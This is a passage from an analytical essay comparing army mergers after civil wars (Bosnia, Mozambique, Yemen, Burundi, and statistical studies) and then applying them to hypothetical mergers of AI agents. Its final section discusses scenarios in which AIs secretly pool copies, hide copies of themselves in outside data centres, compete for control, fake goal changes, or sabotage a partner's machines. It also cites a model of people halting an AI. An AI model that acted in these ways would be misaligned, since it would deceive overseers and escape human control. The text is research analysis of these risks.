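Leaders of Republika Srpska have tried to reverse the merger. In 2021 they demanded the return of powers, including those over the armed forces (Centre on Constitutional Change, *Constitutional Standoff in Bosnia and Herzegovina*). In March 2025 the entity's assembly adopted a draft constitution that provided for a separate army (Kurtic, 2025, *Legislature of Bosnia's Serb-led entity adopts controversial draft constitution*). New laws also rejected the authority of the national police and courts. The entity's interior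 ministry then tried to order the national police agency out of its premises (RUSI, *A Dangerous Standoff*).

The Constitutional Court suspended the laws, and the European Union sent reinforcements to EUFOR, which had replaced NATO's force in 2004. Kallas said there were hundreds of reinforcements in *Speech delivered by High Representative/Vice-President Kaja Kallas at Camp Butmir*. The assembly repealed six of its contested laws in October 2025, and the court struck down the decision on the draft constitution in March 2026. The confrontation was about police and judges, so it did not test whose orders the Serb battalions would follow.

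The Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) describes the army as the national institution in which the three groups cooperate best. It also calls the security situation "stable but fragile" and notes that the army still depends on NATO and EU support for its command and operations. Christian Schmidt, the High Representative, resigned in June 2026 under pressure from the American government, and an American diplomat was filling the post temporarily in October, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026).

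On 30 October 2026 the Security Council unanimously authorised EUFOR and the NATO presence in Bosnia for another 12 months (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). Foreign troops have now been there for almost 31 years, so nobody has yet seen how the country's separate armies, or the regiments that replaced them, behave without foreign troops.

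### Mozambique's small army and RENAMO's remnant

The 1992 Mozambican agreement called for a joint army of 30,000, half from each side, to replace a government army of 75,000 and a rebel force of 20,000. Service was voluntary, and few soldiers volunteered. Most soldiers in both armies only wanted to collect their demobilisation pay and go home, according to The Zimbabwean. In August 1994 President Joaquim Chissano announced that the joint army would have only 11,000 members ready by the October election, 37 percent of the planned number.

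The small army also had trouble with discipline. Soldiers mutinied at the military hospital in Maputo, the capital, in March 1995, and others mutinied elsewhere in the country. Peace Accords Matrix reports that Chissano blamed a lack of civic education, not politics, and proposed replacing the joint command with a direct one. The soldiers came from two armies that had recently fought each other, which presumably made discipline harder to maintain.

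Yet the shortage of recruits probably made Mozambique safer. Most soldiers in both armies left at about the same time, while UN troops were in the country, so neither side faced a large, intact opponent. In Angola two years earlier, the rebels' units had stayed together in their camps.

In Mozambique, RENAMO held back some men and weapons. Small Arms Survey's *Secret Stockpiles* describes disarmament as a missed opportunity for the UN mission. The men RENAMO kept did little fighting for two decades. Krebs and Licklider cite specialists who attribute the peace mainly to military stalemate and exhaustion.

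The violence that returned in 2013 followed a long political decline. In 2000 an attempt to give RENAMO members some provincial governorships failed, partly because of hardliners in the ruling party, FRELIMO, and partly because of RENAMO's disarray. Armando Guebuza, who became president after the 2004 election, set out to make FRELIMO dominant everywhere and won a landslide in 2009. The UK Government's *Mozambique case study* concludes that this humiliated and marginalised the former rebels until some of them took up arms again. RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, also wanted senior posts for his former officers who were already in the army.

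The conflict stayed limited and paused in July 2014. A deal that September offered RENAMO's members an amnesty, jobs in the army and police, and a more politicised election administration. Clashes resumed later, and a further memorandum, listed in the PA-X database of peace agreements, provided for disarming the remaining fighters and placing some of them in the army and police. The demobilisation of 5,221 combatants, 257 of them women, began in July 2019, according to Maputo Accord's *Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration*. RENAMO closed its last base in June 2023.

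RENAMO's remaining force of about 5,000 could ambush traffic and attack police posts, but it could hardly capture Maputo. It was mainly useful for bargaining. The force made the violence of 2013 possible, and it also won RENAMO concessions that elections had not. FRELIMO might have offered nothing to an unarmed opponent, but if FRELIMO had been less dominant, the attacks might never have happened.

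### Five conditions that Yemen mostly lacked

The table compares the four cases with Yemen between its union and its war.

| Case | Outside troops | Shared enemy | One dominant member | Separate territories | Low stakes in central power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1871–1918 | No | France | Prussia | Yes | Yes |
| Emirates, 1971–1997 | No large force | Iran | Abu Dhabi, with Dubai second | Yes | Yes |
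| Bosnia, 1995–2005 | Yes, in large numbers | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Mozambique, from 1992 | Only around the 1994 election | No | The government | Mostly not | No |
| Yemen, 1990–1994 | A few, just before the war | No | Not clearly | Partly | No |

Germany, the Emirates and Bosnia avoided renewed fighting, and all had separate territories and fairly low stakes in central power. Germany and the Emirates also had a dominant member and a common enemy. Bosnia had foreign troops instead, so these three conditions seem partly interchangeable. There are too few cases to tell how much each contributes.

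A shared enemy alone seems to be the weakest protection when forces remain separate. Yemen's leaders merged no units during the Gulf crisis of 1990, and even the Houthis' advance on Aden in 2026 did not bring the factions there under a common command. Bavaria's treaty was more useful because it also specified who would command against the shared enemy.

Dominance helps only when it is large enough to make the outcome of a war obvious. In Yemen, the north won with a three-to-two advantage, but that advantage had not convinced the southern leaders, or most foreign experts, that it would win. The dominant member also has to accept less than complete control, as Prussia did. Salih's army kept going until it had taken Aden.

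North and South Yemen also had separate territories, but they lost much of the benefit by exchanging garrisons. At Amran, northern and southern brigades were in the same camp. Bosnia's constitution kept each army out of the other's territory, so a surprise attack would have had to cross a boundary that NATO was watching.

Yemen differs most clearly from the three cases that avoided renewed fighting in how much depended on holding central power. Bavaria's king and Dubai's ruler did not need to win a national election, and Bosnia's entities kept every power that the constitution had not expressly given to the state. In Yemen's unitary state, one election roughly halved the YSP's share of parliament, and the party had no southern government left to fall back on. Mozambique fits the same pattern, since violence returned after one party had taken almost everything. But autonomy protects the weaker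 side only while the stronger side respects it. Southern Sudan had its own regional government for eleven years, until Nimeiri abolished it.

Yemen's leaders could have made control of the central government matter less by accepting the federation proposed in 1989 or the elected local governments that the YSP requested in 1993. Salih's party resisted the local governments because it feared they would be a step towards secession. That fear was reasonable, since Republika Srpska's leaders have used the institutions that Dayton left them to draft a constitution that provides for a separate army.

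## Whether finishing the merger keeps the peace

Bosnia merged its armies and has stayed at peace, while Yemen kept its armies separate and they fought each other. Trust between leaders could explain contrasts like this even if finishing a merger had no effect, because leaders who trust each other are more willing to dissolve their armies and also have fewer reasons to fight.

### How a symptom can look like a cause

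An invented example shows how misleading the raw numbers can be. Suppose 100 countries sign settlements that promise a merger. In half of them, the leaders trust each other fairly well, and 80 percent of these countries finish the merger while 10 percent return to war. In the other half, the leaders trust each other little, and only 20 percent finish while 50 percent return to war. Suppose also that finishing makes no difference to the risk of war at either level of trust.

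| | Merger finished | Merger unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 40 countries, 4 wars | 10 countries, 1 war |
| Low trust | 10 countries, 5 wars | 40 countries, 20 wars |
| All | 50 countries, 9 wars (18%) | 50 countries, 21 wars (42%) |

War is more than twice as common after unfinished mergers as after finished ones, although finishing them had no effect on whether peace lasted. A researcher who could measure trust would find no difference between finished and unfinished mergers with the same level of trust. In practice, researchers have to rely on things they can count, such as the length of the war, the number of deaths and national income, which capture trust only partly.

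Researchers can observe how a war ended, which is one influence on whether peace lasts. Toft's *Peace through Security*, a working paper on civil wars from 1940 to 2000, reports that war returned after 10 of 81 military victories (12 percent), 7 of 24 negotiated settlements (29 percent) and 4 of 12 ceasefires or stalemates (33 percent). Rebel victories were the most stable, with 2 of 35 breaking down, compared with 8 of 46 government victories. After allowing for the war's length, its death toll and several other factors, Toft estimates that a settlement raised the chance of another war by 26 percentage points. A winner can disband the losing army, as Salih did in 1994, whereas a settlement usually leaves both armies in place. A study that grouped victories with settlements could therefore make single armies appear to prevent war when the peace was due entirely to victory.

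Causation can also run the other way, because a party that has decided to fight will stop merging its forces first. A dataset would record Angola in 1992 as an unfinished merger followed by a war, although UNITA left the new army as part of its move to war.

Trying to finish a merger can also start a war, as in southern Sudan in 1983. If finishing prevents some wars and attempts to finish cause others, the average effect could be near zero even though the merger mattered a great deal in individual countries.

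### What promises to merge predict

Most statistical studies examine what the parties promised, because agreement texts are easier to collect than records of what armies did. In his article for Sustainable Security, Licklider lists four studies, published between 2002 and 2010, that found a correlation between military integration and peace, including Toft's later work. He names Glassmyer and Sambanis as the notable dissenters. He also points out that the correlation could arise because the easier cases are the ones where integration is possible.

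In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Hartzell and Hoddie studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and distinguished four kinds of power that rivals can share or divide: political, territorial, military and economic. In a later book on settlements up to 1999, they conclude that peace is more likely to last when a settlement covers more of these, and that the strongest settlements cover all four. This supports a broad package in which the army is only one part. But parties that can agree on all four probably distrust each other less to begin with.

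*The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009), which covers agreements from 1989 to 2005, hypothesizes that provisions shorten an agreement's life when they require the government to give up more and are harder to carry out. Promising to give up a lot may show that a government is sincere, but it also gives the government more to gain by breaking its word.

In *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, Glassmyer and Sambanis study agreements to bring rebels into the army. They find no significant effect in the short or long term and conclude that integration has not been an effective way to build peace, often because the parties carried it out poorly. They also warn that "military integration" covers very different policies, which should have different effects. They think it works more as an economic mechanism than as a guarantee of security. If so, an army job keeps a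 former rebel from returning to war for much the same reason a civilian job would, and it may not matter much whose orders the recruit obeys.

*Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* (Johnson, 2020) covers 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed 124 settlements between 1975 and 2015. Johnson counts a pair as a success if fighting between them stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. This happened in 72 pairs, or 43 percent.

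Johnson separates two promises that earlier studies had usually combined. About 52 percent of the settlements promised to take rebel soldiers into the national army, but only 19 percent promised rebel leaders a place in the high command, the officer corps or the defence ministry. Settlements that made promises to leaders were much more successful, while promises to soldiers made no significant difference.

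For a settlement with a 43 percent chance of success, the average in the sample, Johnson's coefficients imply that adding a share of the command would raise the chance to about 91 percent, and that adding troop integration instead would lower it to about 34 percent. The margin of error around the 34 percent figure runs from about 12 to 66 percent, so the data are consistent with Johnson's prediction that troop integration has no effect, but also with a large benefit or serious harm.

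Johnson's explanation adds elections to the commitment problem. A government usually also has the advantage in elections, so rebels who disarm before the vote may soon have no political power or weapons. Appointing rebel leaders to command positions helps because it gives them influence over the army that is absorbing their men.

Permanent political guarantees seem to help in a similar way. For an average conflict, Johnson predicts a 58 percent chance of success with no power-sharing, 94 percent with constitutional guarantees that outlast the transition, and 22 percent with a coalition that expires when the transition ends.

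These studies still measure integration on paper. Johnson describes implementation in Angola as on schedule when UNITA rejected the 1992 election, but the parties had by then trained only about a fifth of the planned army. A government that already trusts its opponents may also be more willing to give them commands, so trust could explain both the power-sharing and the peace. Johnson checked whether conditions such as the length of the war or the rebels' strength predicted power-sharing and found no clear pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but there was no measure of trust to check.

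### What happened when the parties carried it out

Far fewer studies look at what happened to the armies. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, examined 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties carried out these terms completely. They think implementation sends a credible signal, because leaders who go through with it have compromised on their war aims and risked a challenge from their own side.

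This is the result most often used to argue for finishing mergers, but it gives that argument only limited support. The sample includes agreements to divide military power, so some parties may have fully carried out terms that kept their forces apart. With 16 cases, one more or one fewer failure changes the failure rate by about six percentage points. War also interrupts implementation, so a study has to establish whether the fighting or the failure to implement came first, which is difficult when a settlement breaks down over several months.

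Bussmann's 2018 study of 77 societies found that war returned more often where rebel forces stayed separate, a condition closer to the definition of incomplete integration used here. It also found a higher risk where the military played an important part in the post-war economy. Bussmann acknowledges that forces may fail to demobilise even when the parties trust each other, because they fear armed groups outside the peace process or a neighbouring state. Like distrust between the parties, such threats could both leave a merger unfinished and bring the war back.

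One of the largest recent studies appears to contradict her result. Koren and Mukherjee (2022), in *Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal*, followed 160 militias and other groups that had fought on the winning or government side, in 144 post-war settings. In their model, conflict resumes by the twelfth year in 94 percent of the settings where such groups entered the security forces, compared with 45 percent of the others. Both figures are high partly because the study counted as few as 25 combatant casualties as renewed conflict. The effect was especially strong after government victories and absent after rebel victories.

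Koren and Mukherjee argue that a militia gains the army's weapons and legal standing when it joins but may stay loyal to its old commanders. Regular officers see the newcomers as unreliable competitors and fill the senior posts with their own people, which the militiamen resent. Renewed conflict was less common where militias were brought into politics instead, at 43 percent compared with 64 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

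The study's definition of integration is very broad, however. It covers individual recruits as well as whole militias that become new battalions or separate official forces. By that standard, Sudan's Rapid Support Forces would probably have counted as integrated for years before they went to war with the army. Many of the mergers in the data would be unfinished by the definition used here, so the study is better evidence against bloc integration than against finishing a merger. Governments may also be most eager to absorb the militias they consider most dangerous, which would make absorption look worse than it is.

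A merger can also provoke groups outside it. Bell and colleagues consider military power-sharing effective at ending violence, but warn that it can encourage smaller groups outside the deal to press their claims by force. Koren and Mukherjee cite a similar problem in Congo, where several militias joined the army and then deserted because they believed others had been treated better.

Berg (2020), in *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence*, shifts attention from soldiers to the institutions that control them. Of the civil wars that ended and restarted between 1960 and 2012, about two-thirds restarted at least three years later, and the average gap was 4.5 years. By then the parties have usually stopped arguing about whether to accept the settlement and are competing over budgets, appointments and laws. Berg describes three ways in which security forces can bring war back at this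 stage:

- They exclude a rival faction, which makes it easier for rebels to recruit.
- Commanders use the resources they control to challenge the government.
- Troops repress a small insurgency so harshly that it grows.

Using original data from many countries, Berg finds that the risk of war was lower where officers came from diverse backgrounds and civilians had real oversight of the forces. A merger can be complete in the ranks and still lack both. In Libya, the government placed rebel militias under new command structures, but war restarted in 2014 when a faction left the army.

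Berg's finding about officers agrees with Johnson's about the high command, although one study measures what the parties did and the other what they promised. Together they suggest that giving former enemies a share of the command matters more for peace than how many of them serve in the ranks. Trust could still explain both results, since a government may appoint officers from a rival group because it no longer fears that group.

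### The eleven mergers that Krebs and Licklider compared

Krebs and Licklider used case studies. Licklider had expected mergers to be hard to carry out but good for peace when they succeeded, but he writes that he reached "precisely the opposite conclusions". The table groups the eleven cases as Krebs and Licklider do and gives part of their explanation for each group.

| Merger and outcome | Countries | What they think lay behind it |
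|---|---|---|
| Shallow, and substantial violence resumed | Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan after 1972, Zimbabwe | In the Philippines the main rebel movement was losing. Its weakness kept the merger shallow and let a rival movement take over the war |
| Mixed, with something close to lasting peace | Bosnia, Congo, Sierra Leone, South Africa | The mergers reflected the terms on which the wars ended. Congo's warlords would not have accepted a strong national army |
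| Substantial, with fairly durable peace | Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique | Stalemate and exhaustion in Burundi and Mozambique. Lebanon's army is too constrained by sectarian politics to prevent a civil war |

Krebs and Licklider accept that deeper mergers were associated with more peace, but they deny that the mergers caused it. They could not persuasively attribute either peace or renewed fighting to military integration in any of the eleven countries. They see a failed merger mainly as a sign that the parties distrust each other or want incompatible things, and they think the same interests and institutions shape both the merger and the peace.

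Congo's place in the middle group was questionable even in early 2015, when the research was completed, because the M23's first war had ended only in 2013. Moving Congo to the first group would strengthen the link between weak mergers and war. It might also weaken the claim that mergers are only a symptom, because the CNDP's surviving network inside the army made the mutiny possible. However, the rebellion also depended on Rwanda's help.

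### The mechanisms they tested

Licklider asked the specialist on each country whether a merger had promoted peace in any of five ways:

- By accepting such a risk, leaders convince others that they sincerely want peace.
- The new army protects the elites, and perhaps the public, while they settle other disputes.
- It employs veterans who might otherwise join someone planning a new war.
- It is a symbol that former enemies can work together.
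- Negotiating the merger builds trust that helps with other issues.

Only the symbolic effect received even a few positive answers, and Licklider thinks it may be the hardest to observe. Krebs and Licklider therefore conclude that mergers do not usually signal commitment, protect communities, employ many potential troublemakers or unite a nation through symbolism.

Asking specialists what they noticed is a reasonable start, but some of these mechanisms are harder to notice than others. It is easy to count how many veterans have found army jobs. But if a mixed army protects a minority by deterring an attack, no attack happens, and a specialist could easily miss the army's effect.

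None of the eleven mergers collapsed because the new recruits fought each other. In Sudan and Zimbabwe, civilian politicians caused the new violence, and even a successful merger could not withstand it. Putting former enemies in one barracks may therefore be less dangerous than it sounds, as long as their leaders are not fighting.

### The danger of a strong army in a weak state

Krebs and Licklider also think that a successful merger can do harm. Courts, tax offices and parliaments take many years to build, while foreign officers can train an army fairly quickly. This may leave a weak state with a strong army whose generals are tempted to interfere in politics or start military adventures abroad. Licklider gives Rwanda as an example of military domination and reduced democracy.

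International actors played a decisive role in five of the eleven mergers and a major one in three more. In Good Authority, Krebs and Licklider cite Hartzell's research, which identifies international mediation as the best single predictor that a civil war will lead to a merger. They suspect that mediators favor merging armies partly because reforming courts and police would threaten more powerful interests. They advise outsiders not to press mergers on reluctant parties, though Licklider accepts that outsiders can help when local leaders want one.

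This advice depends on the risk of military domination, and the evidence for that risk comes from a small number of countries, some with a history of military rule. The finding that mergers rarely cause peace is not enough to justify the advice, because a harmless but ineffective policy would only waste money. Leaving two armies in place is also risky, so a mediator needs to compare that danger with the risk of military domination.

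### How much the eleven cases can prove

All eleven countries in the study attempted a merger, so it compares deep mergers with shallow ones. It provides little evidence about whether to attempt a merger, because it includes no similar parties that signed a settlement without trying to combine their forces.

Selection could also hide a benefit. If mediators mostly become involved in difficult wars, and mediators favor mergers, then countries with mergers started out with a higher risk of renewed war. A merger that reduced this risk to the average would appear to have no effect. Licklider's point about easy cases implies the opposite bias, since parties that trust each other agree to merge more readily. Nobody has shown which bias is larger.

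Even if politics explains why a merger happens, the merger may still help keep the peace. Suppose two leaders want peace but each fears a coup by the other's officers. They therefore mix the officer corps, which makes a coup harder. Good political conditions would be the original cause of the peace, but they would work partly through the merger. Krebs and Licklider allow for this in principle but say they found little sign of it.

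Eleven countries are too few to separate these possibilities statistically. Comparing soldiers within one country avoids some of this difficulty, and Burundi is the best-studied example.

### Burundi's mixed army

Burundi's civil war was largely between a Tutsi minority, which had long dominated the army, and Hutu rebel movements. The ethnic quotas in its peace settlements could have left everyone in the army constantly counting Hutu and Tutsi. Many political scientists expect such quotas to do this and to make ethnic divisions permanent.

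Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration*, tested this with a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who experiences a policy. The army had a fixed retirement age, so soldiers who had passed it left, while slightly younger ones stayed and served alongside their former enemies. Soldiers just either side of the cut-off should otherwise be much alike, so a difference between them probably comes from serving in the mixed army.

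Serving in Burundi's mixed army reduced soldiers' prejudiced behaviour and did not make ethnicity more important to them in a harmful way. Samii also found that the army as a whole became cohesive despite its extensive quotas. The comparison of soldiers on either side of the cut-off is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons between countries, because trust between Burundi's leaders was the same for both groups.

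The study compares only soldiers close to retirement, though, and they may react differently from young recruits. It measures prejudice rather than war, and its design cannot capture an effect that the merger had on everyone, such as making politicians feel safer. Samii also wrote the Burundi chapter for Licklider's project, and his results are compatible with its conclusion that stalemate and exhaustion kept the peace, because soldiers can come to treat each other better without having much influence on whether their leaders start a war.

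In May 2015, during a political crisis in Burundi, General Godefroid Niyombare led a failed coup. World Politics Review's *Burundi’s Military Still Key to Stability Amid Political Crisis*, published the following month, still called the country's ethnically balanced army one of the most successful results of the 2000 agreement. The attempted coup partly supports Krebs and Licklider's warning about generals in politics. A merger can reduce the danger of a war between two armies without stopping officers of the new army from trying to seize power.

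The army was also only one part of Burundi's settlement. Johnson counts the 2000 agreement as failing to end the fighting and the 2003 and 2004 agreements as succeeding. The earlier and later agreements all had rules about the army's make-up, so a promise to integrate cannot by itself explain the difference. Johnson stresses that the later agreements guaranteed Tutsis extra seats in parliament and, in effect, a veto over major laws. These guarantees protected the government's side, which was giving up control of the army. Johnson's theory is mainly about frightened rebels, but the same reasoning applies to anyone about to lose an army before an election they expect to lose.

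### What follows for Yemen

This research does not cover Yemen's union. Krebs and Licklider's eleven cases do not include it, and Yemen is not on Bussmann's list of countries. Johnson includes only settlements between parties that were fighting a civil war when they signed, and the two Yemeni states were not fighting one in 1990.

Even a precise estimate from similar countries would not show whether finishing a merger would have kept the peace in a particular country. In the invented example, finishing had no effect, but war followed 42 percent of unfinished mergers and 18 percent of finished ones. Someone who took the difference as the effect of finishing would calculate that (42 − 18) / 42, or 57 percent, of the wars after unfinished mergers were avoidable, when the correct figure is zero. They would then conclude it was slightly more likely than not that a finished merger would have kept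 the peace in Yemen.

Evidence from inside Yemen is more helpful, and it shows that the unfinished merger was more than a symptom of the conflict. The separate armies clearly made the 1994 war possible in the form it took. Without its own troops, the YSP could have boycotted parliament or organised protests in Aden, but it could not have bombed Sana'a and fought for two months. The exchanged garrisons also gave both sides a reason to strike first.

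It is much less certain that the two leaderships could have finished the merger. The northern command rejected even the first plan, in 1990. Success would have required Salih to accept officers he did not control, or the YSP to give up its main protection. Leaders willing to do that might well have kept the peace with two armies. Krebs and Licklider's account fits Yemen well on this point.

Pressing harder for a merger might also have started the war sooner. Southern leaders facing a firm deadline in 1991 would have had the same reason to fight as they had in 1994, and they might have had more help from their remaining friends abroad. This is speculation, as is the assumption that a deadline in 1990 would have produced a loyal national army.

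The statistical work suggests that a lasting share of political power and a real share of command over both armies would probably have done more for peace than mixing the battalions. The union's power-sharing largely expired with the first election, and that kind of temporary coalition does worst in Johnson's data. The YSP's defence minister had no real authority over the northern command. Sharing power and command might also have made it easier for the YSP to accept mixed battalions later.

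## What the record suggests about partial mergers of AI agents

AI agents with different goals could, in principle, stop competing by becoming one agent. They could both adopt a combined goal, or build a successor that pursues it and hand over everything they control. In a partial merger, they agree to act as one agent but each keeps some resources under its own control, much as Yemen's leaders formed one state but kept two armies. Mergers of AI agents are still hypothetical, so the evidence consists of theory, small experiments and analogies.

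### The proposal to merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai described the idea in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts. They can also merge, but the merged company then has to keep supervising people whose interests differ from its own. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid this permanent supervision by building a third AI and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each AI values them. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, for example, an outcome that scores 10 for the first AI and 5 for the second would score 8 for the third.

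The parents would have to check the successor only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. A whole society of AIs might merge into one this way. But Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) argues that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one.

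Dai returned to the subject in 2019. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on such laws to protect them too. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* points out that copies of one AI, all serving the same person, could coordinate across large parts of an economy without merging any utility functions.

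The scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) includes both kinds of merger. An American AI and a Chinese AI secretly combine hundreds of thousands of their running copies into one interdependent entity so that neither can defect. Later, these two and a third AI design a successor to enforce a treaty among them. The successor has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough special chips for it takes nearly a year, during which the deal could collapse at any time.

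In a reply to an earlier scenario of this type, Gatlen doubts that rival AIs could build a joint successor. The weaker AI could not easily tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it. An AI's values are probably spread throughout its network, so the two AIs might be unable to extract and combine their values in a reasonable time. And if they are the most powerful actors, nobody else can enforce their agreement.

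### The comparisons with war that AI researchers make

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) applies Fearon's and Powell's explanations of war to AI and argues that even a dispute over something indivisible need not lead to war. The two sides could let a simulator they both trust estimate each side's chance of winning, then draw lots with those odds and avoid the losses of a war.

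Gatlen gives a similar example. If open competition had a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving the stronger in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving the weaker in control, both would do better with a lottery that gave the stronger an 80 percent chance of control and the weaker 20 percent. But the loser would have to surrender while it could still fight, which brings back the commitment problem.

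Clifton also compares arms races with AI competition and asks what the Treaty on Open Skies, which let states observe each other's military activities from the air, could teach AI designers about mutual inspection. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. They also cite the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the leadership was incapacitated. It made a threat credible, but left little chance to correct a mistake. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same bargaining theory and argues that commitment problems are especially likely between AI and humanity.

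These comparisons are with rival states, or between humanity and AI. The comparison with armies left separate inside a union, as in Yemen, is a further inference and does not appear in the cited works.

### What would correspond to an army

A party that keeps its own army can still act on its own decisions after formally joining a union. An AI agent could do the same after a merger if it kept its own computing power, copies of itself and credentials (the passwords and cryptographic keys that open accounts and machines). The table matches the main features of unfinished army mergers with AI counterparts.

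| Army mergers | AI agents | What the cases lead one to expect | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intact armies | Separately held computing power, copies and credentials | Either agent can go back to its old goal and fight for it | Strong that this makes conflict possible, weak that it makes conflict likely |
| Exchanged garrisons | Processes that each agent runs on the other's machines | They reassure both sides at first, then become hostages or targets in a crisis | Weak, because it comes mainly from Yemen |
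| Bloc integration | An agent joins the merged system as an intact subsystem | The subsystem keeps its old loyalty and resists being broken up | Moderate, mainly from Congo |
| A merger deadline | A fixed date for handing over computing power | An agent that distrusts the handover may attack shortly before it | Moderate, from several wars, though many deadlines passed without one |

Separate armies did not lead to war in Bavaria or Dubai, where one side was far stronger or the parties had little reason to fight. Under such conditions, AI agents could also keep separate resources without fighting. But the balance of power between them might change quickly, since a better algorithm could make one agent much stronger without new hardware.

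The garrison comparison needs the most adjustment. A host can pause, copy or examine a process on its own machines. It can also cut the power, as Aden's authorities did to the northern camp near the airport, and a process, unlike a brigade, cannot shoot back. But an agent with backups would lose far less with a process than southern Yemen lost with its garrisons, so its rival would gain less by striking first. The danger would be greater if the process held something irreplaceable, such as the only key to a shared account. A guest process might also spy on its host or sabotage it.

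The CNDP's officers wore Congo's national uniform for three years, but many refused to be transferred. This suggests that an AI subsystem is still separate if the merged system cannot retrain, move or replace it without its original owner's consent. The two AIs in the 2026 scenario avoid this by mixing their copies throughout one company's operations, which is closer to individual integration. But one of them later hides copies of itself in outside data centres, so even thorough mixing may not include everything an agent has.

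### An example with a handover date

Suppose two equally strong agents, A and B, announce a combined goal that gives their old goals equal weight. A jointly built system runs on 20 percent of their total computing power, and each agent keeps 40 percent, which it must hand over to the joint system on a fixed date. If both had really adopted the combined goal, neither would gain by cheating. But A cannot be sure that B has adopted it, or that the joint system serves both agents equally.

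The earlier model applies to A's choice, with the same prize, war damage and discount factor of 0.9. At even odds, fighting now is again worth 4.0 to A, while keeping the present arrangement and half the prize indefinitely is worth 5.0. Suppose an honest merger would also make the pooled resources 10 percent more productive, raising the value of A's half to 5.5. If B cheats, or the joint system secretly serves B, A will have nothing left to fight with and will get nothing.

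If A thinks the chance of an honest handover is t, taking half the prize now and handing over next period is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.5 × t.

| A's confidence in the handover (t) | Value of handing over | What A does if the date can slip | What A does if B enforces the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.20 | Hands over | Hands over |
| 80% | 4.46 | Stalls | Hands over |
| 60% | 3.47 | Stalls | Attacks first |

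A would rather hand over than fight if its confidence is above about 71 percent, but it would rather stall under the present arrangement than hand over unless its confidence is above about 91 percent. At 60 percent, it stalls peacefully while the date can slip but attacks if B insists on the date. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but the length of a period matters little. If the agents acted by the hour instead of the year, so that A hardly discounted the next period, the 71 percent threshold would rise only to about 73 percent.

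Handing over in ten equal steps would be much easier for A to accept. If B cheated at the first step, A would still have 36 percent of the total computing power against B's 40 percent. If the joint system stayed neutral and the odds of winning followed computing power, A's chance of winning a war would be about 47 percent. Even if continued peace were worth only 5.0, A would take the first step if it thought B was at least 8 percent likely to be honest.

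By the last step, each agent would have only 4 percent and the joint system 92 percent. If the joint system served both agents, it could easily stop B from cheating. If it secretly served B, the two together would have held 60 percent to A's 40 from the beginning. Small steps therefore protect A against a partner that keeps its hardware, but not against a joint system that secretly serves B.

### Inspecting code

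A computer program might be able to show a rival exactly how it will behave, which no army can do. Clifton describes a program that cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and betrays it otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to a different one, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player normally does better by betraying the other.

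Researchers have begun to test such ideas. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write strategies as programs that could read each other's code, and the models devised ways to analyse their opponent's code and adapt to it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proved the outcome of every pairing of eight programs. A proof-writing AI agent produced some of the proofs, and a computer checked them.

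Other results are less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which code analysis proved so fragile that the best programs ignored their opponents' code. It also cites a 2026 comparison in which models that reasoned better were quicker to betray others in one-round games. This is a bad sign for handovers, because an agent that gives up all its computing power at once may in effect be playing a one-round game.

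Large neural networks are also much harder to read than short programs. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that scientists still mostly do not understand the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, although they have mapped its neural connections. An AI could also make itself easy to inspect after secretly changing something important elsewhere. Clifton gives the example of two robots that read each other's code but cannot verify that the code controls the hand pressing the button.

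Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had no practical applications yet. If it worked, it would clearly favour peace, perhaps more than any other difference between AI agents and armies. The best results so far are for programs far simpler than the agents that might someday merge.

### Rewriting goals

Leaders who sign a merger usually keep their old ambitions, and nobody can simply give them a common goal. An AI that truly replaced its goal with the combined one would have no wish to break the agreement. It could keep its own computing power without endangering its partner, so the merger might be safe even though it was incomplete.

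This possibility is the best reason to expect AI mergers to go better than army mergers, but it depends on being able to verify the change. An agent might pretend to change its goal, or change it and leave behind an old copy of itself that could change it back.

Partly shared goals may also be less reassuring than they seem. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people who can halt an AI. In one example, they halt it wastefully in most situations if it does not care about them, in even more if it cares moderately, and in none once it cares enough. This example does not show that two AIs would behave the same way, but it is a reason not to assume that partly shared goals make two agents partly safe.

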